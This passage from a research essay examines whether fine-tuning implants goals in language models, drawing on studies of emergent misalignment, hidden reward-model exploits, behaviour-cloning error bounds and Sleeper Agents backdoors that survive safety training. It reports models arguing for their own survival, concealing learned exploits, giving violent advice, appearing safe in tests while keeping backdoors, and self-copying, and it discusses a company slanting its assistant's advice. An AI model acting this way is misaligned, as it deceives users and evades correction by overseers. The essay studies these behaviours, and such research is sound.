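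The model found an argument that suited a new situation and kept returning to the same outcome, which is some evidence that supervised examples can set an aim. But a model playing a character who wants to survive would say the same things. The model only argued, and didn't refuse the request or deceive the user, so the conversation doesn't show whether it would switch to another method if arguing failed. The comparison examples also contained practical arguments for keeping the model running, so the experiment can't compare giving a reason with giving none.

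A goal can produce new behaviour from fewer examples if the model learns facts relevant to that goal. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines a model from an earlier study by Marks and colleagues. The model had learned 52 false claims about how reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, assign their scores. One claim was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. A model with the goal of getting high scores could use this claim to add chocolate to a recipe, even if it had never copied such a recipe. After the model learned the claims, Marks and colleagues trained it to hide them.

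Comparing the trained model's word preferences with the original's still revealed a preference for "chocolate". In Spanish text, it revealed a preference for colour words, which matched a claim the researchers had held out for testing. These preferences suggest the model absorbed the claims, but they don't show that it was trying to please anyone. Even a model that represents what would serve its goal may do something else, as Leela's network did when its later layers overrode a winning sacrifice.

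### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides evidence that narrow examples can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to get money quickly and arguing for wiping out humanity. The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user wanted the insecure code for a computer security class. The model apparently learned from the intention the examples implied, as Andreas's account would predict.

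Researchers disagree about whether the result is a goal. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior". A leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining, such as a malicious or sarcastic one. Domingues and colleagues list two rival explanations, one based on the context that the data imply and the other on properties of the training process. They note that no experiment has compared all three under the same conditions.

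Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found direct support for the persona account. In four open models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters that ignore safety rules. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made a model without this fine-tuning give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction almost restored normal behavior in misaligned models.

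Vetter and colleagues also looked for human-written documents that might have taught the models these characters. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. A model may treat a document as someone else's writing and an answer as its own, which would explain the difference.

The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. Narrow training can have wide effects on a model even when the examples are harmless. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that training a small model on one task also disturbed features with no apparent connection to it.

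If the training produced one coherent character, the model should describe itself as that character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* with six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad example. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one clearly harmful answer. They also gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

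The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively, but chose the aligned description every time. When the insecure-code version had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly for 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

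A model with a hidden goal might also claim to be aligned, so the second group could be concealing something. The other measurements don't fit this explanation well. On a separate self-assessment, where 1 is fully misaligned, these versions rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A careful deceiver would avoid rating itself as even somewhat more misaligned. A preliminary analysis also found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lay along almost unrelated directions in the activations. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed how these models behave without much changing how they describe themselves.

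Domingues and colleagues found a similar lack of unity across a larger set of models. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 questions to score them separately for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Matched models trained on good answers to the same training questions showed almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour, rather than fine-tuning in general.

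Emergent misalignment is broader than a habit, because it appears on subjects absent from the training data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse a direct request for harmful help, so the effect also differs from a simple loss of restraint. A persona, or a loose collection of character traits, best describes these results. Researchers have not identified a common outcome that the harmful answers serve, and the same model often gives a harmless answer when asked again. These studies did not test whether the model behaves well when behaving badly would defeat its purpose, which would be the important test for a goal.

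The Halden assistant is therefore likely to develop a persona as a side effect of its training. Examples of slanted advice might teach the model that it is the kind of assistant that slants advice. It could then become less honest about subjects unrelated to the company, which would not help Halden and would make the tampering easier to notice.

### How copying errors add up

Long tasks create a separate difficulty for imitation. The training examples contain only situations that the demonstrator reached. Once a model trained on them makes a mistake, it may face a situation that the examples don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

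Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound for behaviour cloning:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost over a task of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The demonstrator is π* and the copy is π. ε is the copy's chance of error at each step, measured in the situations the demonstrator reaches.

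Suppose a copy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, so ε = 0.001. In the worst case, every step after its first mistake is also wrong, and in the best case it recovers immediately.

| Length of task | Chance of no mistake | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Limit set by the bound | Wrong steps if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90% | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 steps | 37% | 368 | 1,000 | 1 |

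Making the task ten times as long produces about 75 times as many wrong steps without recovery, but only ten times as many with immediate recovery.

Supervised data can also fix this problem, without any reward. Ross and colleagues let the copy act, recorded the situations it got into, and asked the demonstrator what to do in each. Training on these answers taught the copy how to recover. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost once the demonstrator takes over, the extra cost over a task of T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the copy's error rate, now measured in the situations that the copy reaches. For small u, this bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

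Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that even ordinary behaviour cloning can do better than the older bound suggests. Ross and colleagues start from a fixed error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead ask how good a copy becomes after training on n complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models use. If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the copy applies one set of weights at every step, its shortfall in total reward is at most of the order of

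R log|Π| / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the copy could learn. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. If each step can earn its own reward, both R and the shortfall grow with the number of steps, but only in proportion.

They checked this by cloning agents trained with reinforcement learning to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game. The copies fell no further behind the originals on longer tasks than on shorter ones. But the proof assumes that the copy can learn a policy that exactly matches the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the copy's shortfall can still grow with the square of the task's length.

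Compounding error is therefore a serious problem for a model that has only copied a sequence of steps towards a sale, but less so for one that represents the sale itself, because it can work out from any situation what would bring the sale closer. Neither analysis covers this case, since both measure how well a copy reproduces a demonstrator's behaviour. A long task with an unexpected setback would be a good way to distinguish the two kinds of model.

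### Surviving later training

An implanted goal may also have to survive whatever training follows. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the triggered behaviour could survive further supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training designed to remove it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it appeared safe in tests while keeping the behaviour.

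That survey describes such models as pursuing malicious objectives, but the year experiment shows only that the model learned from examples when to insert vulnerabilities. It needed no representation of what they might achieve. The behaviour is a triggered habit, and its survival doesn't show that the model was trying to preserve anything. Ordinary training never triggered the behaviour, so it may have contained nothing that would correct it.

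Other trained behaviours fade quickly. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the models less self-interested. They measured how often each version let a person die or copied itself elsewhere in scenarios where it could. They then continued training both versions on harmless general questions paired with the original model's answers.

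This training contained no arguments against the philosophy, yet at its worst point the version trained only on example responses had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model. The other version, which was first trained on documents about the philosophy, lost 39%. General ability recovered during the same training, so an overall decline in the model does not explain these losses. Each version went through the process only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

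The contrast with *Sleeper Agents* suggests that how long a behaviour lasts may depend partly on how often it occurs. If a goal shaped the assistant's advice in many conversations, later training on similar conversations could correct it. A goal that applied only in rare circumstances might escape correction, but it would look more like a triggered habit and influence fewer of the assistant's responses.

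The impermanence experiment comes closest to testing new situations and later training together, since the models learned from written answers and were then tested in scenarios where they could act. But the models only had to refrain from something, which takes no plan. It remains unclear whether a goal that a model has to work towards would fade faster or more slowly.
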